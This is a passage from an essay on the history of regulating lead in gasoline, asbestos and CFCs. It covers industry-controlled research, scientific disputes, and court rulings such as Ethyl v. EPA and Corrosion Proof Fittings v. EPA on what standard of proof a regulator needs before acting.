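Patterson's main complaint was about the word "normal". Kehoe used it for the lead levels he usually found, and readers took it to mean natural and therefore harmless. Kehoe replied that doctors had always used "normal" to mean usual. That may be so, but the confusion also affected his comparisons. His supposedly unexposed group had about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. If that group and the exposed one both had enough lead to do slight damage, comparing them would show no difference, and he would conclude that lead at that level is safe.

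The same air measurement could then support opposite conclusions, because one microgram of lead per cubic meter was a hundredth of Kehoe's safe level but, by Patterson's estimate, 2,000 times the preindustrial level. When Senator Edmund Muskie asked at the 1966 hearings whether it was logical to separate natural from typical levels, Patterson answered, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead."

Patterson's evidence made harm plausible but did not prove that typical Americans were ill. He wrote that they suffered "severe chronic lead insult" because their lead levels were far above natural ones, though only about a third of the level at which doctors diagnosed poisoning. In April 1968 the magazine *Scientist and Citizen* devoted an issue to the dispute. Its editors reported broad agreement on how much lead was in the environment and where it came from, but wrote that nobody could yet say clearly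 whether low exposure was harmful. This was a fair summary, but the Lead Industries Association, the trade association for lead producers, objected. In *"Scientist and Citizen" Publication Report on Lead Intoxication and LIA's Reaction* (1968), it told its board that the issue was "misleading and extremely objectionable". The association and its public relations firm were arranging for the magazine either to print the association's reply or to send the association's pamphlet to all of the magazine's roughly 5,000 subscribers.

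When the journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's 1965 paper, he called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology but recommended publishing the paper so that others could demolish it. Needleman (1998) reports in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that men from Ethyl offered Patterson research money for results favorable to the company. He refused, and then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. Some Caltech trustees tried to have him fired. Much of this comes from a letter Patterson wrote 27 years later, so it is harder to establish why he lost the contracts than that he lost them.

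The 1966 hearings showed the value of a second set of data. Kehoe testified that lead in Cincinnati's air had not increased since 1937, although traffic had grown. Patterson pointed out that the federal air-sampling network had found lead levels rising there. Kehoe's early samples had come disproportionately from industrial sites, which could explain his result. Even so, when the National Academy of Sciences reviewed airborne lead for the EPA in 1972, its consultants included two people from the Kettering Laboratory, three from DuPont and one from Ethyl. A DuPont scientist drafted the section on lead compounds in gasoline. The academy did not invite Patterson until its next report on lead, in 1980.

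### Lead in children's teeth

Early evidence of harm below Kehoe's threshold, or after recovery from poisoning, had not been followed up. In 1943 Randolph Byers reported behavior problems in 20 children who had survived lead poisoning, but the work stopped. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline*, writes that industry officials had offered Byers research money and threatened to sue when he refused it.

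Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and pediatrician, had public money because the federal government had begun to fund research on children and lead in the early 1970s. He also had a better way to measure exposure than blood tests, which mainly show lead absorbed in recent weeks and so miss what a seven-year-old swallowed at two. Teeth store lead, and children begin to shed them in their first years of school. Needleman's team collected baby teeth from first and second graders in two towns near Boston and measured the lead in the dentine. None of the children had been diagnosed with lead poisoning.

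A 1979 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* compared 58 children with high lead levels in their teeth and 100 with low levels. The high-lead group had an average IQ of about 102, against nearly 107 for the others, and did worse on tests of attention and language. None of 39 other factors, including the mother's IQ and the family's social class, explained the gap. Teachers who did not know the lead levels also rated the classroom behavior of 2,146 children, and bad reports became more common as lead levels rose.

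The industry called a difference of four or five IQ points small, which is true for one child but not for a population. If IQ follows the usual bell curve and the average falls by five points, the share of children below 70 rises from 2.3 to 4.8 percent, and the share above 130 falls from 2.3 to 1 percent.

The study had weaknesses, and its opponents used them. In 1982 a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data. An EPA expert committee found his analysis inadequate, but the agency's science advisers accepted it after he redid it. In 1991 two psychologists who had testified for lead companies filed a complaint of scientific misconduct. Kovarik traces the idea to a law firm representing Ethyl. The University of Pittsburgh, where Needleman worked, held a hearing, and federal officials reviewed the case. Both reviews cleared him of misconduct but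 faulted the paper's account of how he had chosen the children, so Kovarik's statement that the inquiry vindicated him is a little generous. The journal printed a correction in 1994.

By then the conclusion no longer depended on him. In 2005, Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven studies covering 1,333 children in several countries and found that IQ fell with rising blood lead even below 10 micrograms per deciliter. (These units are close to Kehoe's, because a deciliter of blood weighs a little over 100 grams.) American children under six averaged 16.5 micrograms in the mid-1970s, so the typical level had been harmful, as Patterson suspected.

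### Asbestos: one study the state owned and one the companies owned

The asbestos industry faced a good independent study much earlier. In 1928 the British government sent a medical inspector of factories, Edward Merewether, to examine asbestos textile workers, and Charles Price, an engineer, to look at the dust. They did not need the companies' permission, because factory inspectors had a legal right of entry. Merewether examined 363 workers for fibrosis, or scarring of the lungs:

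| Years in the industry | Workers | With fibrosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 (26%) |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 (32%) |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 (54%) |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 (81%) |

He saw only people still at work, not those too sick to continue, so the true rates were probably higher. The government published the report in 1930, and dust controls followed the next year. The controls applied to certain factory processes but did not protect the men who installed insulation.

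In 1936 a group of American companies led by Johns-Manville hired the Saranac Laboratory in New York State to expose animals to asbestos dust. Under the agreement, the companies owned the results and would decide whether and in what form to publish them. In 1943 the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, told Johns-Manville that most of the mice in a group of 11 had developed lung tumors. He died in 1946 without publishing this finding. When the companies reviewed the draft report in 1948, they agreed to remove the references to cancer and tumors, and the article that appeared in 1951 did not mention them.

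The documents establish both the contract and the deletion, but the meaning of the mouse results is open to dispute. Gardner used few mice, possibly from a strain prone to tumors, and lacked proper controls. He knew this and asked the National Cancer Institute to finance a better experiment, but it turned him down. It is also unclear how much publication would have changed, since stronger evidence was already public. In an official report for 1947, Merewether recorded lung cancer in 13 percent of people who had died with asbestosis, against 1.3 percent of those with silicosis, a similar scarring caused by silica dust. Still, the weakness of the experiment was a reason to publish it with caveats or repeat it, and the companies did neither.

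The Sumner Simpson letters show a similar attitude toward publicity. In 1935 the editor of the trade magazine *Asbestos* asked Simpson, president of the brake-lining maker Raybestos-Manhattan, whether she could print something about asbestosis after years of leaving it out at the industry's request. Simpson wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Brown agreed that the disease should get as little publicity as possible. The letters surfaced in the 1970s, when injured workers sued. Nobody seriously disputes the wording, but the companies have denied that it proves a conspiracy to hide the danger. They correctly point out that the letters concerned a trade magazine, and that medical journals were free to write about asbestosis and did so. But a worker was more likely to hear about a hazard from his employer than from a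 medical journal.

Companies that held the records could still lose control of the findings. In 1955 the British epidemiologist Richard Doll reported on 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in the dusty parts of a Turner & Newall factory. Eleven had died of lung cancer, when national death rates predicted fewer than one. The company had given him access and then tried to stop publication, but he published anyway.

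Irving Selikoff, a physician at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, worked from the insulation workers' union rolls rather than company records. The rolls listed every man in the trade in the New York area. With the pathologist Jacob Churg and the statistician Cuyler Hammond, he traced 632 men who had joined before 1943 and counted their deaths through 1962. The old rolls included men who had since retired or fallen ill, whom Merewether had missed. Forty-five had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, when 6.6 such deaths would have been expected at national rates. Four had died of mesothelioma, then a very rare tumor. Asbestosis, the disease the industry had mainly discussed, caused only 12 deaths.

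The obvious objection to the 1964 paper was its lack of data on smoking. Insulation workers probably smoked more than average, but most American men of that generation smoked too, so a difference in habits could not plausibly account for a sevenfold excess. Smoking also doesn't explain mesothelioma. The men were exposed to asbestos more lightly and intermittently than factory workers, which made it hard to argue that the problem was limited to a few dusty plants.

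### The CFC makers' panel

In 1972, two years before Molina and Rowland's warning, DuPont invited other CFC producers to discuss what happened to the gases after release. Nineteen companies set up a Fluorocarbon Panel, run through the chemical manufacturers' trade association. The panel paid university and government scientists to do the research, and the scientists published their results in journals.

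One project that the industry helped to carry out tested the companies' best defense. Molina and Rowland had assumed that nothing near the ground destroys CFCs. If some unknown process in the lower atmosphere or the oceans removed most of the gas within ten or twenty years, the danger would be much smaller. From 1978 the panel financed five stations, in places as far apart as Ireland and Tasmania, that measured CFCs in the air several times a day. To interpret the measurements, scientists also needed to know how much gas had been released, which only the companies knew. The companies gave their production figures to an accounting firm, which published the totals. The project's results, which began to appear in 1983, implied that CFCs last for many decades.

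The trade association also joined NASA and other agencies to sponsor the 1987 research flights into the Antarctic ozone hole. Instruments on the aircraft detected high levels of a chlorine compound where ozone was disappearing.

But aerosol companies also paid for an American tour by a British scientist who ridiculed the ozone theory. Producers repeatedly asked governments to wait for the panel's results, which shows that an industry can fund honest research and still use the wait for it to argue for delay.

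### What made the difference

DuPont helped to found the Kettering Laboratory and also brought the CFC makers together, so the difference isn't simply that the CFC makers were more honest. The Fluorocarbon Panel published its research, while Saranac's sponsors owned the results, but publication doesn't explain the difference either, because Kehoe published for decades. His data misled doctors more than silence would have, because hardly anyone else was measuring lead in people.

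The CFC panel never had that kind of monopoly. Molina and Rowland worked on public grants, NASA had its own ozone program, and anyone with the right instrument could sample the air. If the panel's scientists had reported a convenient but wrong result, others could have caught it, just as data from the federal network showed that Kehoe's claim about Cincinnati was wrong. The evidence that ended the deadlock over lead and asbestos also came from people who could collect it without a company's consent. Merewether had a legal right to enter factories, Selikoff used a union list, Patterson sampled snow and seawater, and Needleman collected children's teeth donated by their parents. Doll, who did need a company's consent, was the exception, and much depended on his refusal to back down.

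The rule in force probably mattered as well. Under the Kehoe rule, an unanswered question did Ethyl no harm, so the company had little reason to want an outsider to answer it. By the late 1970s, the CFC makers had already lost most of the American spray-can market because of a theory and some supporting measurements. If regulators are willing to act before they have proof, a company that believes its product is safe needs evidence that others will trust, and they won't trust research that the company can suppress. This can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was formed before anyone proposed a ban, but it fits the panel's later willingness to fund a test that could go against it.

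Even the CFC arrangement had gaps. The sponsors chose which questions to finance, and they naturally gave priority to searching for unknown processes that might remove CFCs. No law required them to let the scientists publish or to release production figures, which outsiders could not have reconstructed accurately. AI developers, who alone can examine their models before release, have the same choice about what to disclose.

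## The 1976 ruling that let a regulator act on risk

In 1970 Congress gave the new EPA the power the Surgeon General had lacked in 1925. Under the amended Clean Air Act, the agency could control or ban any gasoline additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". But the EPA carried the burden of proof because it was the party asking for a change, and its evidence on gasoline was incomplete. Needleman's study of children's teeth did not appear until 1979. Whether the agency could act before then depended on what "will endanger" required it to show. The lead industry took that question to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which answered it in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

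The EPA announced in January 1971 that it was considering limits on lead in gasoline. It first tried to name the amount of airborne lead that was dangerous, but gave up after critics pointed out how much people's lead intake from food varied. It then argued that many people already absorbed too much lead from all sources combined, and that gasoline was the easiest source to cut. In October 1973, in a case brought by the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, the court gave the agency 30 days to decide. On November 28 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in their gasoline over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon.

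### What the agency could show

The companies accepted that lead is poisonous in large amounts and that some of the lead in the air gets into the blood, but they disputed how much. The EPA answered partly with Kehoe's own data. It set a warning level of 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, half of Kehoe's threshold, and estimated how much airborne lead would bring a person to that level. One of Kehoe's volunteers, S.W., had reached 40 by swallowing 600 micrograms a day. The agency assumed that an adult absorbs about a tenth of the lead in food, so S.W. was absorbing about 60 micrograms a day, of which an ordinary diet supplied 20 to 30. A person who breathes 20 cubic meters of air a day, with 5 micrograms of lead in each, and absorbs 30 percent of it gets 20 × 5 × 0.3 = 30 micrograms. With 30 more from food, that person would reach the warning level within a year. The air in parts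 of several large cities already contained that much lead, though the concentration was far below the level Kehoe considered safe.

Two experiments supported the calculation. In Albany, New York, volunteer prisoners spent 23 hours a day in a sealed chamber. Among those who breathed air with 10.9 micrograms of lead per cubic meter, blood lead rose from about 20 to 37 in 18 weeks. It did not change in a control group that ate the same diet and breathed nearly clean air. In the other experiment, a man spent 160 days in a hospital-style unit, eating food with a tracer form of lead that researchers could distinguish from the lead he inhaled. The air contained 2 micrograms of lead per cubic meter, a common city level, and supplied about 28 percent of the lead in his blood, compared with the 29 percent the EPA's formula had predicted. That study had only two participants, a serious limitation.

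Studies of the general population were harder to interpret. The largest, in seven American cities, found no relation between the lead in a city's air and the lead in its residents' blood. New Yorkers, for example, had less lead in their blood than Philadelphians, although New York's air contained more. But within each metropolitan area, city dwellers consistently had more lead in their blood than suburbanites. The EPA relied on this difference and discounted the comparison between cities because diets differ from one city to another.

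The EPA hypothesized that young children were swallowing lead from exhaust that had settled in dust. About half of all children between one and three eat things that are not food, and dust in residential parts of American cities averaged 1,636 parts per million of lead, compared with the usual 2 to 200 elsewhere. The EPA agreed with the industry that old paint caused most acute lead poisoning in children, but argued that dust added to it.

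### Actual harm, probable harm or risk

Ethyl, DuPont, two other manufacturers and the refiners' trade association asked the court to strike down the limits. They argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm, which is close to what Kehoe had demanded in 1925. As a fallback, Ethyl argued that the harm must at least be probable. It also wanted the EPA to judge gasoline lead "in and of itself", without adding the lead from food and paint.

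In December 1974, a three-judge panel sided with the companies, voting two to one to set the limits aside. It held that the agency had misread the statute and that its evidence did not support its conclusion. The opinions were published the same week that another appeals court approved a strict workplace limit on vinyl chloride, a carcinogen used to make plastic. According to a comment in Environmental Law Reporter, *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline*, that court had in effect made the industry prove that it could not meet the limit. Federal judges were thus taking opposing approaches when the full D.C. Circuit agreed to rehear the lead case. In March 1976, the full court reversed the panel by five votes to four.

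Judge J. Skelly Wright, who had dissented on the panel, wrote for the majority. He started from the ordinary meaning of "endanger". He reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so a law that allows action against danger must allow action before anyone is hurt. Wright also noted that another section of the same act let the EPA list only pollutants with an "adverse effect" on health, and he assumed Congress had chosen the different words on purpose.

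He also rejected Ethyl's fallback argument, holding that danger combines the probability of harm with its severity. A regulator may therefore act on a small chance of a great harm or a larger chance of a lesser one. He described the required risk as inversely proportional to the harm. Taken literally, this means a harm ten times as bad would justify action at a tenth of the probability, but the court gave no figure for the threshold.

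Wright drew on a 1975 case about a mining company that dumped asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, the source of several towns' drinking water. Inhaled asbestos was known to cause cancer, but nobody had shown that swallowed fibers did, and a study had found no fibers in long-time residents. A federal appeals court still ordered the dumping to stop, on what it called "an acceptable but unproved medical theory", because the possible harm was so grave. It gave the company a reasonable time to comply because the risk was somewhat remote. Wright thought the EPA's evidence on lead was much stronger, and the agency had also chosen gradual cuts. The precedent was not fully independent of Wright, because the judges had borrowed their reading of "endanger" from his earlier panel dissent in the lead case.

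Ethyl wanted the agency to consider lead from gasoline alone. Wright replied that if air supplied 30 micrograms of blood lead and food another 30, neither amount would be dangerous by itself, but the total of 60 would be. He compared Ethyl's test to asking what harm the fifteenth sleeping pill does to someone who has swallowed fourteen. Under that test, the agency could never restrict any source of lead, except possibly paint.

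The majority also explained why certainty would come too late. People had breathed lead at then-current levels for only 15 to 20 years, so nobody had yet been exposed to them for a lifetime. No unexposed population remained for comparison, and researchers could not ethically give people large doses to get faster results. The court therefore held that the EPA could draw conclusions from trends, imperfect data and suspected relationships, but could not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

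The burden of proof stayed with the EPA. The agency still had to gather the evidence, publish its reasoning and answer critics, and the record ran to more than 10,000 pages. The companies did not have to prove anything to keep selling. But the court lowered the standard of proof in two ways. The agency had to show a significant risk instead of an injury, and the judges asked only whether its conclusion had a rational basis. The ruling allowed the agency to act on a risk but did not require it to, and Wright conceded that the court might well have upheld a decision not to restrict lead in gasoline.

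Two judges in the majority disagreed about how closely a court should examine such evidence. Chief Judge David Bazelon thought that "technically illiterate judges" should leave the science alone and insist on open procedures that let scientists criticize an agency's work. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that judges had to learn enough to tell whether a decision was rational. The disagreement matters because how strict a standard of proof is in practice depends on the court that applies it.

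### What the dissenters got right

Judge Malcolm Wilkey, who wrote the panel's opinion, argued that actual and potential harm could not be separated for a product people had used for 50 years. The best proof that leaded gasoline would harm the public, he reasoned, would be evidence that it already had. He also said that people could assess a risk only from facts.

This is a good argument about a product whose effects people have looked for, but Kehoe's laboratory had done most of the looking.

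Wilkey's criticism of the EPA's evidence was more damaging. The agency claimed that a small but significant share of urban adults had too much lead in their blood, but the seven-city study had found at most three of 1,935 people at or above the warning level. The EPA relied instead on groups such as garage workers and parking attendants, without explaining why. Wilkey also mocked the assumption that diets differ too much to compare New York with Philadelphia but not too much to compare Harlem with Scarsdale, a rich suburb. The Albany experiment avoids that objection because the prisoners all ate the same food. But it could not show how many Americans were over the warning level, so the claim about adults remained the weakest part of the case.

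Wilkey had support within the government. The White House science office and the departments of the Interior, Commerce, and Health, Education and Welfare had all told the EPA that its health case was weak. He also complained that some of the studies behind the final rule had arrived too late for proper public comment. The majority answered that the agency had put each study in a public file and sent many to Ethyl.

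The two sides were closer on the law than the vote suggests. Wilkey now considered the dispute over the legal standard largely semantic and accepted the EPA's phrase "significant risk of harm", but insisted that the agency establish the causal link with facts. Judge George MacKinnon, the fourth dissenter, agreed that the act was strongly precautionary. He wanted to send the rule back so the agency could take comments and improve its evidence.

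### Congress adopts the reading

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and in August 1977 Congress rewrote the clause. The EPA could now act if, in its judgment, an additive's emissions cause or contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" public health or welfare. Each change settled a point that the companies or the dissenters had raised. Congress replaced "will" with "may reasonably be anticipated", so the agency no longer had to predict harm with confidence. It added "contribute to", which answered the argument that lead from gasoline had to be judged in isolation. It also added the reference to the agency's "judgment", which Wilkey had pointed out was in other sections but not this one.

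Congress put similar wording into the sections on cars, factories and aircraft. The House committee explained in its report that the wording was meant to let the agency assess risks without waiting for proof of actual harm. In 2007 the Supreme Court noted in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that Congress had made the change to approve the *Ethyl* ruling.

### The phase-down and the blood tests

At the start of the 1970s, American gasoline contained an average of just over two grams of lead per gallon. Litigation and fuel shortages delayed the EPA's original schedule for reducing lead, and the agency later changed how it counted.

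| In force from | Limit, grams of lead per gallon | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| January 1978 | 0.8 | all gasoline |
| October 1980 (planned for 1979) | 0.5 | all gasoline |
| November 1982 | 1.1 | leaded gasoline only |
| July 1985 | 0.5 | leaded gasoline only |
| January 1986 | 0.1 | leaded gasoline only |
| January 1996 | banned for road vehicles | |

The 1982 limit was no looser than the previous one, though it looks looser, because it counted only leaded gasoline. The previous limit averaged lead across the whole gasoline supply. When half of that supply is unleaded, an average of 0.5 allows 1.0 in each leaded gallon, and the allowance grows as more drivers switch to unleaded.

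Lead use in gasoline was also falling for a reason unrelated to health. From the 1975 model year, most new American cars had catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so a separate EPA rule required stations to sell unleaded fuel. To justify that rule, the agency had to show only that lead damages a converter, which an engineer can demonstrate on a test bench. That was much easier to prove than harm to a child, and the court upheld the rule two years before it upheld the health-based limits.

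Between 1976 and 1980 a national health survey took blood from nearly 10,000 people aged six months to 74 years. Joseph Annest and colleagues at federal health agencies reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1983. Average blood lead fell from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per deciliter, or 37 percent, while lead in gasoline fell by roughly half. Blood lead fell in both sexes and among Black and white Americans of all ages, so changes in the survey's sample could not easily explain the drop. Old paint could not easily explain it either, because most of that paint was still on the walls.

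Blood lead fell more than the EPA's evidence implied. If inhaled lead supplied 28 percent of a city dweller's blood lead, halving it should have lowered the total by about 14 percent. Some of the difference probably came from food, because canners were using less lead solder. But much of it fits the dust hypothesis, that people also swallowed gasoline lead that had settled in dust. The court had treated this hypothesis as a secondary reason for the limits, and Wilkey had treated it as speculation.

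The findings came while the EPA was reconsidering its lead limits at the request of a White House task force on deregulation. In early 1982 the agency proposed to relax the limits for some refiners, but that autumn it tightened them. The D.C. Circuit largely upheld the new rule in 1983 and remarked that the evidence would justify banning lead from gasoline entirely. A later round of the same survey found an average blood lead level of 2.8 micrograms per deciliter in 1988–91.

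The best evidence that lead from gasoline was getting into people's blood came from removing it from the fuel. Researchers could not have run that test while leaded gasoline was everywhere. This is a serious problem for the Kehoe rule, under which restriction has to wait for evidence. The before-and-after comparison showed where the lead came from, but it still took studies like Needleman's to show what the lead did to people. A restriction can also achieve nothing if the suspected product turns out to be harmless.

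Other countries took longer. More than 100 still sold leaded gasoline for cars in 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme began a campaign to end it. In 2010 Innospec, by then the main remaining producer of tetraethyl lead, pleaded guilty in the United States and Britain to charges over bribes to officials in Iraq and Indonesia to protect the trade. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021.

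Before banning a fuel additive, the EPA had to find that emissions from its likely substitutes would be less dangerous. The court held that this duty did not apply to limits short of a ban. Refiners turned to MTBE, an additive that raises octane and reduces smog, as a replacement for lead. By the end of the 1990s, MTBE had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater, as McGarity recounts in *MTBE* (2019). Even a full finding might have missed this, since the statute covered emissions, not leaks.

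### Benzene and the demand for a significant risk

In 1980, the Supreme Court was stricter with another regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets limits for workplaces. OSHA had cut the permitted level of benzene in factory air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia at high doses. OSHA assumed that no dose of a carcinogen is safe and chose the lowest limit it thought industry could meet. In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the *Benzene* case, five justices voted to strike down the new limit.

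No opinion had a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, held that OSHA first had to show that workplaces were unsafe at the old limit, meaning that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might well be. He did not demand scientific certainty, and he allowed the agency to use cautious assumptions. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, Justice Lewis Powell agreed that OSHA had failed to carry its burden and thought that the costs of a limit must also bear a reasonable relation to its benefits. Justice Thurgood Marshall, for the four dissenters, accused the plurality of ignoring the plain meaning of the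 statute.

*Benzene* did not overrule *Ethyl*, because the two cases concerned different laws. Both rulings used the phrase "significant risk", and neither required proof that someone had been hurt. *Ethyl* allowed more doubt, since the EPA had to persuade judges that its conclusion was rational, while OSHA had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed. The EPA's claim about urban adults might well have failed the *Benzene* test, though its case about children was stronger.

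The stricter test delayed one protection and blocked another. After the Court struck down OSHA's benzene limit of 1 part per million, the agency estimated that exposure to 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths among every 1,000 workers over a working lifetime, and in 1987 it adopted the same 1 part per million limit again. The second rule was much better supported, but workers waited seven more years for it. In 1985 the Labor Department found too little evidence of a significant risk to justify tighter limits on dust in cottonseed mills, even though, according to a Justice Department brief, every medical expert agreed that the dust had some biological effect and recommended medical checks for workers.

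### The word "endanger" in 2026

The wording Congress wrote in 1977 is still in the Clean Air Act, and regulators have applied it to pollutants other than lead. In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, a finding that became the basis for emission limits on cars and trucks. The D.C. Circuit relied on *Ethyl* when it upheld the finding in 2012. In 2023 the EPA made a similar finding about lead from small propeller planes, which still burn fuel containing up to about two grams of lead a gallon.

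On February 12, 2026, the EPA repealed the 2009 finding, along with all federal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. Its main argument, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*, is that it lacks authority to set vehicle standards "for the purpose of addressing global climate change concerns". Seventeen health and environmental groups sued within a week, and a coalition of 24 states, with cities and counties, followed in March. In June, environmental and health groups filed a further suit, this one over the agency's procedure, as Chemnick (2026) describes in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*. Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on a blog that favors the repeal, complained in mid-August that the court had still not scheduled briefs on the main issues.

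The agency mainly argues that global warming lies outside this part of the act, however strong the evidence is, so the repeal does not depend on a return to the Kehoe rule. If the courts agree, "endanger" could keep its precautionary meaning for pollutants such as lead but lose its largest modern use.

*Loper Bright* (2024) affects *Ethyl* more directly. Wright gave the EPA's interpretation of "will endanger" great deference, but the Supreme Court has now told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The precautionary reading should survive, because Wright also relied on the plain meaning of "endanger" and Congress then wrote the idea into the text. Judges still defer to agencies on scientific judgments, but that deference protects whichever conclusion an agency reaches. An EPA that chose not to act on uncertain evidence could cite Wright's concession that the court might have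 upheld the same choice about lead.

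## The 1991 ruling that struck down the US asbestos ban

In July 1989, the EPA banned nearly all asbestos products. It had started work on a ban ten years earlier, and a panel it appointed had reviewed more than a hundred studies. By then, no one in the US government seriously disputed that asbestos causes cancer. In October 1991, three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out most of the ban. The judges didn't doubt the danger, but the EPA lost because the law also required it to show that a ban was the right response, and it had done far less work on that question.

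*Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (Smith, 1991), the court's opinion, describes a ban in three stages. It was to cover floor materials, clothing, roofing felt and cement sheets by August 1990, most brakes by August 1993, and pipe, shingles, coatings and the remaining brakes by August 1996. The EPA expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if it gave less weight to lives saved later, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

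To find that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" under TSCA, the EPA had to weigh its harm against its benefits, the availability of substitutes and the economic cost. The EPA then had to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements".

The judges in the *Ethyl* case had asked only whether the EPA's conclusion about lead had a rational basis. TSCA required courts to set aside a rule that lacked "substantial evidence". Judge Jerry Smith treated this as a stricter test, though he accepted that evidence can be substantial without outweighing the evidence on the other side. He also held that the agency carries a heavier burden to justify a ban than to justify a milder restriction.

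### The options between no action and a ban

TSCA listed seven kinds of measure, including a total ban, limits on quantity, warning labels, record-keeping and notices to customers. Smith read the list as running from the most burdensome measure to the least. He wrote that the EPA should have started with the least burdensome and worked out the costs and benefits of each in turn before concluding that only a ban would be adequate.

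The EPA had compared only two situations, the existing rules and no asbestos at all. It had considered five versions of the ban, but they differed only in their dates. It hadn't calculated what stricter workplace limits would achieve, because it believed that no level of exposure was free of risk. Judge Smith replied that Congress had not told the EPA to reduce risk to zero. He pointed out that banning almost any product would make the world safer.

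The missing calculation could have changed the result. The asbestos companies claimed that stricter workplace controls could cut workers' exposure from brakes and similar products by as much as 90 percent. The EPA expected its ban on those products to save about 102 lives. If deaths fall in proportion to exposure, a 90 percent cut would have saved about 92 of those lives, and the ban would have saved only about ten more.

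The EPA had good reasons to doubt that the controls would work. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023), a history based on internal EPA records, reports that nearly two-thirds of the exposed workers were in workplaces too small for safety inspections. The workplace limits of the time also relied heavily on respirators. But the agency didn't estimate how many lives the controls would save if compliance were only partial. Smith held that the EPA could not simply assume the government would enforce its own rules badly.

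He went further in one sentence, writing that the ban could not stand "if there is any other regulation" that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Taken literally, this required the EPA to prove that no milder rule could ever work, even though a company could always suggest another one. The lead industry had complained of a similar burden, saying that nobody can prove a product absolutely safe.

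### Counting lives and dollars

Economists usually discount future costs and benefits, giving them less weight the later they come. At 3 percent a year, the rate the EPA used, $100 due in 30 years counts as about $41 today. The agency presented some calculations that discounted only the costs and others that also discounted the lives saved. Smith insisted on discounting both, because otherwise they would be compared in different units.

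He also objected that the EPA discounted lives from the date of exposure, not the date of illness. This increased the ban's estimated benefits because asbestos disease takes decades to appear. Preventing an exposure today that would cause a fatal cancer in 30 years counts as one life saved under the EPA's method and 0.41 under the court's.

The EPA also made the ban look worse by counting its benefits only up to the year 2000, a period of 13 years, and calling all later ones "unquantified". It then argued that these later benefits justified the cost. Smith noted that a 20-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than 30 years after the analysis ended. He accepted that unquantified benefits could tip a close case, but not that they could serve as a "trump card" to justify any cost. So the EPA lost partly because it had understated the benefits of its own ban. This result is less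 perverse than it looks, because a court can't check a number that an agency hasn't supplied, and the EPA could have supplied this one.

The opinion gives the EPA's estimates for individual products:

| Product | Lives saved by 2000 | Cost of the ban | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
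| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |

The EPA's 1983 guidance, which Rothschild quotes, valued a life at between $400,000 and $7 million in 1982 dollars. Only the bans on paper and gaskets had a cost per life saved near that range. Smith noted in a footnote that swallowed toothpicks kill about one American a year. Over 13 years, those deaths would total more than twice the number of people the EPA expected to save by banning pipe, shingles and roof coatings.

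The EPA had little data on workers who repaired or removed asbestos products, so it estimated their exposure from similar work. This raised its estimate of the lives saved by the gasket ban from about 7 to 32. The agency adopted this method after its hearings had closed, so the companies had no chance to question it. The EPA also raised its estimate of the number of workers who installed and removed gaskets from 768 in 1984 to more than 50,000, without explaining the change.

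### Asbestos pipe, step by step

Asbestos-cement pipe carried water and sewage, and buyers valued its strength and resistance to corrosion. If banning it saved three lives before 2000 at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, the cost per life was about $43 million to $76 million. To break even at $3.7 million per life, the middle of the EPA's 1983 range, the ban would have had to save about 30 people even at the lower cost, after allowing for inflation. It would have had to save about nine times as many lives after 2000 as before. This is possible for a disease that takes decades to develop, but the EPA did not try to show it.

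The estimate of three lives was also doubtful. The pipe industry said the EPA had assumed exposure times that were too long, and the agency more or less admitted it. Instead of redoing the calculation, the EPA argued that it had underestimated exposure elsewhere, because contractors seldom followed workplace rules, and that the errors roughly canceled out. Smith rejected this argument because the agency could not defend one wrong estimate by revising another.

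Cities that stopped buying asbestos pipe would mostly buy PVC or ductile iron pipe instead. PVC is made from vinyl chloride, a known carcinogen, and the EPA conceded that making PVC pipe might be as dangerous to workers as making asbestos pipe. It also conceded that the cancer risk from making iron pipe could be comparable, but said, without giving evidence, that this estimate was probably too high. Smith noted that the EPA had estimated in another proceeding that PVC plants might cause up to 20 cancer deaths a year. He compared this with the fraction of a life a year that the pipe ban would save.

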